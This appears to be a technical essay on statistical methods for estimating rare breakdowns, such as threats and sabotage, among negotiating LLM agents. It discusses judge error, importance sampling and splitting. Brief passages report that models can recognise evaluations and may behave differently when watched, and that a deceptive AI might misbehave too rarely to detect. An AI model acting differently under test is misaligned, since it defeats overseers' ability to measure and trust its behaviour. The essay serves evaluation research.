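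Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, changed only the layout of the instructions given to two agents playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions described both agents as strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoff. With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

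Other changes had little effect. Showing the agents the history of the game in a different format usually changed cooperation by less than ten points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, the length of the agents' memory did not significantly affect how much agents with similar views clustered together, and showing them ten posts at a time instead of five increased clustering only slightly. A tester can't tell in advance which details matter, and those that matter for one model may not matter for another.

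Some runs should therefore use new wordings of existing scenarios. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) worked out how to divide a fixed number of model calls on a widely used knowledge test. The best plan added new questions first and, once those ran out, new wordings of the old ones. For bargaining tests, this suggests that a tester who can't write any more scenarios should reword the existing ones before repeating any word for word.

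### When the scoring rule is wrong

The counts so far rely on the scoring rule identifying breakdowns correctly. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and a judge model wrongly flags one normal run in 1,000. A million runs would then contain about 100 breakdowns and about 1,000 false flags. Even if the judge flags every breakdown, about nine flags in ten are false, and the apparent rate is about 11 times the true one.

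Such a judge also makes a zero-failure test unreliable, because an agent that always reaches agreement would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without being flagged.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with the same problem at Pinterest, where an LLM estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. Let q be the share of real breakdowns that the judge flags, f the share of normal runs that it flags by mistake and a the share of all runs that it flags. Then

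a = q·b + f·(1 − b),

and solving for the true rate gives

b = (a − f)/(q − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. With q at 90%, f at one in 1,000 and 109 flags in 100,000 runs, it gives a breakdown rate of one in 10,000.

That answer depends heavily on f. If the judge's false-flag rate is 0.9 in 1,000, the same 109 flags imply a breakdown rate of about 2.1 in 10,000. If it is 1.1 in 1,000, the formula gives a negative rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both error rates from a set of runs that people have labelled, but estimating f to within 10% would take about 384,000 runs known to be normal. The correction also becomes unstable when q is not much larger than f (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). When breakdowns are rare, it takes far less work to have a person read the 109 flagged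 transcripts and discard the false alarms.

Reading the flagged runs does not reveal the breakdowns that the judge missed. If the judge catches a share q of all breakdowns, n runs without a confirmed flag rule out only rates above about 3/(nq). A judge that catches half of all breakdowns doubles the number of runs needed, and one that catches 22% raises it from 2,995 to about 13,600.

Some automated checks catch no failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The gate reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a few fixed checks. A judge model also commented on the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but its comments had no effect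 on the gate. When q may be zero, a record without flags sets no limit on the failure rate, and the correction formula can't recover one.

The judge was better at spotting faults within a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than faults it could find only by comparing several messages. Bargaining breakdowns are mostly of the second kind, because they depend on the whole exchange of offers. When the tester knows both parties' limits, a mechanical check like the one in TERMS-Bench avoids much of this problem.

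If a judge model is necessary, the tester can measure q by giving the judge transcripts of known breakdowns. If the judge flags all of 59 such transcripts, q is at least 95% with 95% confidence, and the upper bound on the breakdown rate rises by only about a twentieth. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence. The known breakdowns must also be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange if no real ones have occurred.

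Repeated ratings from the same judge are a poor substitute for independent ratings, because a judge that misreads a transcript usually misreads it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied the design effect to repeated ratings on an answer-verification benchmark and found that ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

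### From the test to deployment

All these corrections apply to the pool of scenarios the tester drew from. Real negotiations may include disputes nobody thought to write down, and more runs from the same pool won't reveal how agents handle them.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the newest model from each of three major companies did better than its predecessors. An agent that recognises a test might avoid threats because someone is watching, or make them freely because nothing is at stake, so the measured rate could be too low or too high. The size of the effect is uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for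 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested, but also a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

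## Importance sampling of negotiations

If an agent fails to reach agreement once in 10,000 negotiations, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around a million ordinary runs. Importance sampling can greatly reduce this number. The tester alters one or both agents so that they fail often, runs the negotiations, and then mathematically corrects the estimate for the alteration. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single test can still be badly wrong if the altered agents fail in different ways from the originals.

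### The estimator

Let y be the complete transcript of a run, p(y) the probability that the original agents produce it, and q(y) the probability that the proposal does. The proposal is the altered system that the tester actually runs. As before, X(y) is 1 for a breakdown and 0 otherwise. The breakdown rate is the total probability of all the transcripts that end in breakdown:

b = Σ p(y) · X(y).

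Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

b = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · X(y).

This is an average over runs of the proposal, in which each breakdown counts for its weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y), instead of for 1. A tester who makes n runs with the proposal therefore estimates the rate as

b̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) · X(yᵢ).

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is b, if the proposal can produce every breakdown that the original agents can. A breakdown with q(y) = 0 never appears in the sample, so weighting can't correct for its absence. The proposal doesn't need to be able to produce transcripts that end in agreement, because they count as zero whatever their weight.

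Suppose an agent receives up to four offers, each better for both sides than no deal. It refuses each offer with probability 0.1, and the talks collapse if it refuses all four. Its breakdown rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The proposal is a version of the agent that refuses each offer with probability 0.5, so it breaks down in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of runs. Each breakdown has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016. In 1,500 runs the tester should see about 94 breakdowns, which give an estimate of 94 × 0.0016/1,500, or about 1 in 10,000.

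To compare the two methods, take the variance of one run's contribution and divide it by b². For ordinary runs this relative variance is (1 − b)/b = 9,999. For the proposal it is

0.0625 × 0.0016²/0.0001² − 1 = 15.

The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the relative variance, so the proposal needs about 667 times fewer.

| Chance that the proposal refuses an offer | Runs that break down | Weight of each breakdown | Relative variance per run | Runs for a 10% standard error |
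|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the original agent) | 0.01% | 1 | 9,999 | about 1 million |
| 0.3 | 0.81% | 0.012 | 122 | 12,200 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 0.0016 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.00042 | 3.2 | 316 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.00015 | 0.52 | 52 |

A proposal that refused every offer would do even better. Every run would break down with a weight of 0.0001, so a single run would give the exact answer. In general, the ideal proposal produces only breakdowns, in the same proportions as the original agents do. Angell and colleagues, who applied importance sampling to harmful answers from language models, point out that sampling from this ideal is usually impossible. The ideal proposal is easy to find here only because the example has a single, known way to fail.

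### Weights for two agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given everything before it. The probability of a transcript is the product of these probabilities over both agents' turns, so its weight is a product of ratios:

w(y) = ∏ (buyer's turns) p(turn | talks so far)/q(turn | talks so far) × ∏ (seller's turns) p(turn | talks so far)/q(turn | talks so far).

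If the tester alters only the buyer, every ratio for the seller is 1, so the second product drops out. The seller may well act differently when it faces a tougher buyer, but this doesn't affect the weight, because each ratio compares the chance of the same reply given the same negotiation up to that point. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for a model talking to a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work.

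Altering only one agent can reduce the variance less than altering both. Suppose the buyer and the seller must each refuse twice for the talks to collapse, again with probability 0.1 each time. If the tester raises all four probabilities to 0.5, the relative variance is 15, as before. If the tester raises only the buyer's two, the talks collapse in 0.25% of runs, each with a weight of 0.04, and the relative variance is 399, which is still 25 times lower than for ordinary runs.

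To compute the weight, the tester needs the probability of every token in the altered agent's turns under both the original and the altered version. Developers and anyone running a model with open weights can get these probabilities, but customers of a closed model usually can't. The methods tested on language models require such access. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights because it builds the proposal by changing the model's internals. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs the full set of next-token probabilities from two versions of the model.

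If the agent reasons privately before each message, the weight has to include the reasoning too, even when the scoring rule uses only the messages. An agent that always picks its most likely token makes no random choices. All the randomness then comes from the scenario or the counterpart, so the tester has to alter one of those instead.

Long dialogues make the weights unstable. Suppose the proposal also changes the agent's wording slightly, in ways unrelated to refusing, and each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.01. Over 100 tokens, the relative variance in the four-refusals example rises from 15 to about 42. By 650 tokens, or roughly 500 words, it exceeds 10,000 and importance sampling no longer has an advantage over ordinary runs. At 1,000 tokens it is about 335,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same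 effect, in which modest differences at each token build up into a few enormous weights.

One remedy is to alter as little as possible. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes this approach for testing self-driving cars, where the proposal changes only the variables critical to a crash and leaves the rest of the traffic natural. Angell and colleagues can switch from the altered model back to the original partway through an answer, so that every later token has a ratio of 1. In a negotiation, the tester could alter only the choice to accept, refuse or leave, and let the original agent write everything else. The weight would then have one ratio per decision instead of one per token. This would be easiest if the agent stated its choice in a fixed format before writing its message.

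### Breakdowns that the proposal misses

Suppose the agent in the four-refusals example has a second way to fail. Once in 2,500 runs, it answers the first offer with a threat that ends the talks. Its true breakdown rate is about 5 in 10,000, and threats cause four fifths of the breakdowns. The tester doesn't know about the threats and alters the agent only to refuse more often. The altered agent makes a threat just once in 100,000 runs.

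A test of 1,500 runs has a 98.5% chance of including no threats. In that case, the tester sees about 94 breakdowns, all with the same weight, and reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%. The usual upper confidence bound would be about 1 in 8,600, although the true rate is 1 in 2,000. In the other 1.5% of tests, a threat appears, and its weight of 40 pushes the estimate to about 2.7%, more than 50 times too high. The average over all possible tests is still correct, but that doesn't help a tester who runs only one. With the original agent, the same 1,500 runs would have had a 45% chance of including at least one threat.

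Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that make the problem clear. In terms of one run,

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + D/r,

where r is the proposal's breakdown rate and D is the variance of the weights among its breakdowns, divided by their squared average. With refusals alone, r is 0.0625 and D is zero, which gives 15. With threats included, the first part is still 15 but the second is about 64,000. The proposal is then 32 times worse than ordinary runs, even though it produces far more breakdowns.

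The standard diagnostics don't reliably detect when a proposal covers some kind of failure badly. One diagnostic is the effective number of runs, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. It falls when a few weights dominate. For 94 breakdowns with equal weights it is 94, the best possible result. Yang and colleagues use a version of this measure while building their proposals, but warn that it can stay high however badly the proposal covers a kind of failure that hasn't appeared.

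Another check is whether the weights of all runs, including agreements, average 1. In this example the missing threats lower the average by only 0.0004, which is too little to detect because chance alone moves it by about 0.02 in a test of 1,500 runs. Looking for one dominant weight would reveal the problem only in the 1.5% of tests where a threat appears, since the run with the threat supplies over 99% of the estimate. A tester can also repeat the estimate with a proposal built in a different way. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, both proposals may have missed the same failures.

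Mixing in some ordinary runs limits how large the weights can get. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling from a mixture of systems is often called umbrella sampling. If each run has an even chance of using the original agent or the refusing one, and its weight is calculated from its probability under this mixture, no weight can exceed 2. The relative variance in the example falls from 64,000 to about 3,100, which is still somewhat worse than the 1,999 from ordinary runs alone.

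If the tester learns about the threats and adds a third version of the agent that makes a threat in half its runs, the relative variance falls to about 5. Most of the reduction in variance therefore depends on knowing how the agent can fail, so searching for failures is useful even though it doesn't give their probabilities.

Angell and colleagues also mix the original and altered models, but at every token. This guarantees that every possible answer can appear, though long answers can still have large weights. With an even mixture, each token's ratio is at most 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰.

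A hard constraint requires an upper bound on the breakdown rate, and importance sampling helps much less with that. With an even mixture of original and altered runs, the true rate can be up to twice the mixture's rate. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 5,990 clean runs of the mixture, twice the number needed without importance sampling. If the tester could prove that no breakdown had a weight above 0.0016, four clean runs would be enough. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from an assumption about how the agent can fail, and a clean record provides little evidence for that assumption.

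A judge model's false flags also inflate the reweighted estimate, and a single one can inflate it a lot. In the four-refusals example, a run in which the agent accepts the first offer has a weight of 1.8. If the judge flags that run by mistake, it counts as much as 1,125 real breakdowns. Someone should read every flagged run with a large weight.

### Results from single language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling on models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than the models in current agents. Each model was given random strings of tokens and always output its most likely next token, so only the input was random. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would output a particular token, with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model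 calls, and the estimates were checked against 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

But importance sampling only works if it finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, wanted a method that doesn't need such inputs, because a deceptive AI system might misbehave too rarely for anyone to find an example. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes several attempts, none of which had beaten importance sampling at the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work in Wu and Hilton's setting.

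Three studies from 2026 instead hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often randomness in the model's choice of words leads to a bad output. All three test a model on its own, with no other party to negotiate with.

| Study | Models | Events | Lowest rates checked | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | Harmful answers; for two models, also flattery and invented facts | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
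| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with about 0.12 and 2.6 billion parameters | Chosen words, or profanity, in short texts | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for GPT-2 Small on word events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write safer code | Insecure or faulty code | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled runs per batch, where direct counts can take hundreds of thousands |

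For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 answers from an altered model with 10,000 from the original. The two estimates of the rate of harmful answers agreed for most requests, and the method could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from as few as 500 samples. It helped most where harmful answers were rarest. A stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but also more uneven weights, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose its strength.

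However, 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which the original model gave no harmful answers at all. Some of the estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. The one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4's answer about xenophobic attitudes also comes from importance sampling. If the altered model missed a common way of giving a harmful answer, these figures are too low and the effect of rewording was smaller than it seemed. Angell and colleagues checked the high end, and the rewordings they estimated to be most dangerous quickly produced harmful answers in ordinary sampling.

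Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate another way. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model's next-token probabilities give the probability of that word at each step, even in texts where it never appears, so the researchers could measure rates near 1 in a billion.

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a separate proposal distribution for each event. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, it needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million samples and about 950 times as much computing, even counting the computing used to train the proposal distribution. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 Small's rarest events were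 typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to determine whether an agent's rate is just above or below a limit.

The savings were much smaller when an event could happen in several ways. For three given words in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. When the same words could appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold, or about 11-fold after accounting for training. A bargaining breakdown is probably more like the second case, since talks can collapse after many different sequences of offers and replies.

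Training takes computing too, so the method isn't worthwhile for every rare event. For three words in a fixed order with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much computing as ordinary sampling, and it only began to use less at about 1 in 33,000. Training also needs a signal that shows when the model is getting closer to the event. If the event is the appearance of a chosen word, the word's probability works well. For a failed negotiation, the signal might be the chance of refusing the next offer, but a proposal trained on this could miss breakdowns caused by threats.

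Yang and colleagues also found that average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, can make a bad estimator look good, because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value while an overestimate has no such limit. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet the improvement over ordinary sampling, measured by squared error, was largest for this event. They therefore measured errors in factors of ten, which makes severe underestimates visible.

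Reichherzer and colleagues give a practical example of missed failures. Their method, ALE, estimates how often a model still writes faulty code after training to make it safer. It takes samples from a version of the model in which the failure is common. Its main estimate extrapolates from these samples to the low failure rate of the trained model, and a second estimate reweights the same samples. Of 41 main estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. On single lines of code, which tend to fail in one way, reweighting was as accurate as the main estimate, with a typical error of about 35%.

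For whole functions, which can fail in several ways, the reweighted estimate was sometimes far off. In one case, the direct count found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000, but the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate, so a tester without the direct count would have seen a precise but wrong result. None of the programs behind the 21 failures had appeared among the altered model's failures. In another case, a single rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

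A third case shows how such a gap can arise. Training had taught the model to use a safe loading function when asked to read a file safely, and the altered model was meant to bring back the unsafe function. But the fully trained model's eight failures in 100,000 runs all came from programs that used the safe function and didn't handle an error raised by a malicious file. The reweighted estimate was about 24 times too low and the extrapolated one about 8 times too low. Estimates for a negotiating agent trained not to make threats could be too low for the same reason if its remaining breakdowns came from misunderstandings.

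Strengthening the alteration can also cause these errors. In a separate experiment on 35 targets, Reichherzer and colleagues used a much stronger alteration than they had originally selected. The typical error stayed at about a third, but the estimate for one target became 283 times too low. At a milder setting, a single output had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that target, and that output didn't appear in the stronger test. A small typical error across many systems is therefore weak evidence that the estimate for any one of them is correct.

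### From one model to a negotiation

No published study seems to have applied importance sampling to a dialogue between LLM agents. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a model breaks safety rules in multi-turn conversations, but it works in stages instead of reweighting runs, and the other party is a user. The closest use of importance sampling with several interacting parties is in testing self-driving cars.

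*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that puts a self-driving car in simulated traffic. At each dangerous moment, the simulator identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest risk and makes it perform hazardous manoeuvres more often, while the other vehicles drive normally. The importance weight is a product of probability ratios for the altered vehicle's actions, so the tester doesn't need to know how the self-driving car works internally.

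A customer could test a closed negotiating agent in the same way by altering its counterpart. Suppose the counterpart makes a final offer with a one-minute deadline in one run in 1,000, and talks break down in 5% of those runs and in no others. The breakdown rate is then 1 in 20,000. If the tester has the counterpart set such a deadline in half of all runs, 2.5% of runs break down, each with a weight of 0.002, and the relative variance falls from 19,999 to 39. This works because the tester controls the counterpart and knows how much more often it sets a deadline. It wouldn't help with the four refusals in the earlier example, because the randomness there comes from the agent's own decisions.

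The driving test can miss failures too. The simulator identifies hazardous manoeuvres using a model of human driving in place of the car under test, so it doesn't make a situation more common if the car would fail there but a person wouldn't. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The simulator alters nothing in quiet traffic, so crashes there keep their natural frequency. The test doesn't undercount them on average, but observing them still takes a very large number of runs.

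Reweighting also estimates only the failure rate in the original simulation, which may differ from the rate in deployment. Liu and colleagues deal with this by adjusting how often simulated drivers make various errors until the mix of crashes resembles real accident statistics. A bargaining test would need similar records of how often real counterparts use each tactic.

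## Estimating from stages and near misses

Many more negotiations come close to breakdown than break down. To bound the breakdown rate from a count of near misses, the tester also has to know how often a near miss turns into a breakdown. Splitting estimates both rates in stages, by copying the runs that have come closest to breakdown. It doesn't alter the agents, so the tester needs no importance weights.

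### Three stages to a threat carried out

Suppose the breakdown of interest is a threat carried out, and agents always reach it by the same route. In 5% of runs, one side rejects the other's final offer. A threat follows 2% of those rejections, and the agents carry out 1% of the threats. The breakdown rate is

b = P(rejection) × P(threat | rejection) × P(carried out | threat) = 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01,

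or 1 in 100,000.

The tester plays 1,000 runs and saves the state of the talks whenever one side rejects a final offer, which should happen about 50 times. The tester then starts 20 copies from each saved state, which continue with fresh random choices. About 20 of these 1,000 copies should reach a threat. The tester makes 50 copies of each of those, and about 10 of the resulting 1,000 runs should end with the threat carried out. Multiplying the three observed shares gives the estimate.

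If each run passes a stage with probability p, the share that passes in n independent runs has relative variance (1 − p)/(np). When the errors are small, the relative variance of the product of these shares is approximately the sum of the relative variances for each stage.

| Stage | Share that pass | Expected passes in 1,000 runs | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final offer rejected | 0.05 | 50 | 0.019 |
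| Threat made | 0.02 | 20 | 0.049 |
| Threat carried out | 0.01 | 10 | 0.099 |
| All three | 0.00001 | | 0.167 |

The square root of 0.167 is 0.41, so the relative error is about 41%. Direct sampling needs about 600,000 complete runs to match that. The staged method uses 3,000, and most of those are shorter because they begin partway through the talks. Using five easier stages, each passed by a tenth of the runs, would reduce the error to about 27% with 600 runs per stage.

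Splitting can also support an upper confidence bound. Suppose the tester sees 50 rejections and 20 threats, but no threat is carried out. Multiplying the exact 98.3% upper bounds for each stage gives a bound of about 1 in 110,000, with 95% confidence overall. A direct test would need about 330,000 runs without a breakdown to give the same bound. A hard constraint needs this kind of evidence, but the bound holds only if the runs at each stage are independent and there is no other route to breakdown.

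### Copies with the same history

The runs at the later stages are not independent. Collecting 1,000 separate threats would take about a million ordinary runs, more than direct sampling needs. The 41% is therefore a best case, which assumes that the rest of the talks don't depend on which rejection or threat they started from.

In practice some rejections are worse than others. Suppose that when one copy of a saved state passes the next stage, another copy does so about 11% of the time, instead of the average 2% or 1%. That is an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. The design effect is then 2.9 for the second stage, with its 20 copies per state, and 5.9 for the third, with 50. The total relative variance rises to about 0.75 and the relative error to about 86%. Direct sampling would need about 134,000 runs to match that, so the saving falls from 200-fold to about 45-fold. It falls further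 if threats that came from the same rejection are also alike. If the saved state settles everything that follows, copying it adds no information beyond the original 1,000 runs.

Using more first-stage runs and copying each one fewer times reduces this problem. A tester can also repeat the whole procedure several times from scratch and measure how much the estimates vary. This variation includes the effect of shared history, so the tester doesn't have to guess the correlation.

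The tester must be able to restart the talks from the saved point. For two chat agents, this means saving the transcript and any private notes. If the agents share a machine, the tester must also restore its files and running programs to their state at that point. A customer of a closed model could do this without seeing token probabilities, as long as the provider doesn't hide reasoning that the agent relies on later.

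### Measuring closeness to breakdown

Most negotiations have no natural stages, so the tester needs a measure of how close each unfinished run is to breakdown. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that the ideal measure is the probability that the run will end in the rare event, given everything that has happened so far. Nobody knows that probability, but a usable substitute only has to separate the runs more likely to break down from those less likely to.

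The gap between the two sides' latest offers is easy to compute. If the seller asks for 78 and the buyer offers 66, the gap is 12. A wide gap is normal in the opening rounds, so it is probably better to compare the gap with what is usual at that round, or to check whether it has stopped shrinking. Neither check would catch an agent that walks out when the gap is only 2 because it considers the offer unfair.

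A judge model could count hostile replies instead, but tone can be misleading. In Andric's electricity-rationing talks, DeepSeek's agents usually softened their positions but never reached agreement. An agent that plans to sabotage its counterpart also has good reason to stay polite.

Defining stages by position on an escalation ladder, such as the one in Payne's war games, works well for disputes that escalate one rung at a time. It works less well for disputes that skip rungs, as some in Payne's games did after simulated accidents.

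All of these measures work worst when a breakdown comes without warning. Suppose that once in 20,000 runs the agent in the three-stage example sabotages its counterpart straight after a routine exchange. The true breakdown rate is now 6 in 100,000, but the product of the three stage rates is still 1 in 100,000 because the sabotage skips all three stages. A tester who looks for sabotage in every run might notice it, but the 1,000 opening runs have only a 5% chance of including a case.

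### Results from language models

Liu and colleagues propose Weighted Ensemble sampling, which comes from molecular simulation. The method starts many responses, each with an equal share of the total probability. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups, then copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones so that all groups are about the same size. It keeps each group's total probability the same and splits it equally among the group's new members. The estimate is the total probability of the finished responses that count as the rare event.

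Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however the method forms the groups. The grouping affects only the variance, which grows when responses with very different chances of reaching the event share a group. Their test on toxic stories shows that good grouping matters a great deal. It used TinyStories-33M, a very small story-generating model. The event, a toxic continuation of one innocent opening, had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000.

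| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal state at first, then by a toxicity score | Up to 2.16 times |
| By the toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

Scoring toxicity throughout was less than half as efficient as not splitting at all, because the first few words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end. Hostile replies early in a negotiation may be a poor guide too. Even with the best grouping and 14,336 samples per estimate, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 1.6 times the true rate. A twofold gain is also much smaller than the 200-fold gain in the three-stage example, where two clear warning signs precede every breakdown.

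Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests. In three categories, Llama gave harmful answers between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time. For these categories, the combined grouping's estimates from 1,024 samples differed from direct counts by 14% to 26%, while the importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues was off by 31% to 129%. These rates are high by the standards of this field, and the lowest reference rate is based on only about 25 harmful answers.

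Testers can also reuse saved runs if they revise the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of toxicity after their test, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, and rescored the stories they already had. Estimates from the groupings that used the model's internal state were within about 2% of the new rate, while two methods built around the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. Someone testing bargaining agents could likewise rescore saved runs to count threats made as well as threats carried out.

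*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, uses splitting to estimate how often Wu and Hilton's one-, two- and four-layer models produce rare single-token outputs. It measures closeness by how far the target token's score is behind the leading token's. The method copies the model's internal values instead of its text. It then nudges each copy at random so that the copies don't stay identical, and rejects any nudge that would take a copy back below the current level.

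Whether this beat earlier methods depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The study scores an estimate p of a true probability q with

∫ (from q to p) (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, guessing ten times too low costs about as much as guessing ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs nearly five times as much. With the even-handed penalty, splitting beat the best earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With the harsher penalty the earlier method won, because it tends to overestimate. For checking a safety limit the harsher penalty seems more appropriate, since an underestimate can lead to false certification. Some of the worst underestimates from splitting arose because the method nudges its copies according to a simplified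 distribution of internal values, which has the wrong tails.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random 40-token prompts make a model produce runaway output, such as a reply of 20,000 tokens or more, using only the models' replies. They set the stages as they went rather than in advance. They sent 1,000 prompts, kept the tenth that drew the longest replies, and altered those prompts at random, rejecting any change that took the reply below that group's cut-off. They repeated this until enough replies reached the target.

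For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would produce about one such reply on average. In each of four comparisons on other settings, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons cover.

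This design would suit an agent that always picks its most likely word. Copying such an agent's run halfway through only reproduces the run. A tester can instead alter the scenario slightly, for instance by moving a deadline or a private limit, and keep the change if the talks come at least as close to breakdown as before. The result depends on which scenarios the tester starts from. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to generate the random prompts, their estimate for Nemotron Nano 9B changed from 0.9% to 55%.

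None of these studies tested a negotiation, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes the whole field as still in its infancy.

### Disputes that reset and disputes that carry over

Splitting gives the breakdown rate for one encounter. Over many encounters, the risk also depends on whether a dispute that stops short of breakdown is over or later resumes from the stage it had reached. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be by reanalysing a 2024 test in which Gemini 1.0 models attempted a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started each model ten times at each milestone, and every attempt failed. Passing a milestone is the bad outcome, like a dispute going from a rejected offer to a threat.

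If every milestone has the same success probability p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%, so at 97.5% confidence the record is compatible with values up to 8.8%. Now suppose the agent makes B attempts at single milestones in use. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Such a streak can start in at most B − 3 places, so the risk is at most

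(B − 3) · p⁴.

With p at 8.8%, this risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more precise calculation by computer extends that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, and the same clean record keeps the risk below 1% for only 10 attempts.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by up to 16 if they don't. To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the tester needs about 1,200 clean runs in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

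A bargaining agent starts afresh if it forgets each deal and meets a new counterpart every time. Two firms' agents that trade every day may instead carry over an unpaid invoice, a standing threat or a record of past insults. If a dispute with four steps to breakdown has one chance to advance each working day, 10 attempts take two weeks and 169 take about eight months.

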